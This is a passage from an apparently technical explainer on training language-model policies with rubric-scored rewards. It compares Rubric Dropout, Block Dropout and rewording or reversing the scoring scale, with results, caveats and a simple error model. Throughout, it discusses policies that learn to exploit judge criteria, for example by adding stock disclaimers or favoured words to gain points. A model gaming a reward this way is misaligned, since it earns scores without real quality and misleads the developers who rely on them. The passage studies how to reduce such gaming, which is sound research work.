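Dropout reduced the decline but did not stop it. In science, the policy with 50% dropout lost 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The difference persisted when the researchers extended training to two full passes through the data.

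A developer who can use the stronger judge would gain more from stopping early than from dropout. The best checkpoint without dropout scored 67.5% in science, about 10 points above the late-training average with dropout. Dropout is more useful when nobody can tell which checkpoint is best, and it can be combined with early stopping.

The smaller medical gains may not be reliable. Yang, Guo and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy in medicine twice with 50% dropout. The late scores were 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% for the single run without dropout. The 3-point gain they report comes from the better run. The gains of 6 to 7 points in science are harder to attribute to chance, although each comes from a single run.

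Dropping too many criteria also does harm. With 60% dropout in medicine, the late score was 27.7%, slightly below the score without dropout, probably because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes a good answer. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers in a group did worse still, at 27.0%, possibly because it increased the reward for the criteria the policy was learning to exploit.

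Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If three criteria reward an answer for mentioning the same fact, dropping each with 50% probability removes all three only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the reported comparisons. But the largest gain compares the later run of each method for the medical policy with repeated runs. In the earlier runs, Block Dropout scored 1.1 points lower than ordinary dropout.

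The tests were fairly independent of the training judge, since the stronger judge came from another company and the test rubrics differed from the training rubrics. But both judges scored by rubric, so the results don't show whether readers without a rubric would prefer the answers.

Dropout needs no extra judge calls during training, but it does need rubrics with many criteria. The medical rubrics here averaged about 30. Dropout cannot be applied to a reward with a single overall rating. When it omits a safety criterion, an answer that violates that criterion is not penalized for it in that step. Exempting safety criteria from dropout would be a sensible precaution, though Yang, Guo and colleagues have not tried it.

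### Varying the wording and direction of the scale

A developer could apply the same idea to the scoring form by writing several versions of the scale that describe the same quality, some with 5 as the best score and some with 1. At each step, the training code would randomly choose a version for each prompt and convert reversed scores back. All the answers in a group should share a version, so that any shift common to their scores cancels out.

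Neither Yang, Guo and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues tested this. Rubric Dropout changes which criteria count but not their wording, and Kim and colleagues averaged scores from both directions of the scale but did not train a policy.

The reason to expect some benefit is simple. Let the score of answer $i$ under version $j$ be

$$S_{ij} = Q_i + C_i + W_{ij}$$

Here $Q_i$ is the answer's quality, $C_i$ is an error that all versions share, and $W_{ij}$ is an error specific to version $j$. Averaged over $J$ versions, the answer's lead over its group is

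$$(Q_i-\bar{Q}) + (C_i-\bar{C}) + \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\left(W_{ij}-\bar{W}_j\right)$$

where the bars mark group means. If the word "openly" earns an extra point under only one of four versions, its average bonus is a quarter of a point. A stock disclaimer that earns a point under all four keeps its full bonus. Varying the scale therefore weakens habits that suit one wording but leaves a fault that every wording shares.

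Averaging scores across versions completely removes the errors specific to one version only when those errors cancel. For example, if a judge tends to write higher numbers for confident answers, averaging its scores from the original and reversed scales can cancel that tendency. But if the judge treats confidence as a sign of quality, it will overrate confident answers on both scales, and reversing the scale won't help.

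The benefit of rewording the rubric is less certain under GRPO. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, even a small preference caused by one version's wording can produce a full-sized advantage whenever that version is used. The policy could still learn the habit that version favors, though from fewer groups. Rewording can also change the rubric's meaning by accident, and the policy then learns a mixture of different goals.

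Varying the scale needs one judge call per answer, while averaging both directions needs two. To test whether varying it helps, a developer could train some policies on one fixed version and others on several, then score them all on a wording not used in training. In the invented medical assistant results, varying the wording should reduce the part of the gain that was specific to the training scale. The part shared by both honesty scales could remain even if it came entirely from stock disclaimers, so the developer would still need blind comparisons and a calibration test.
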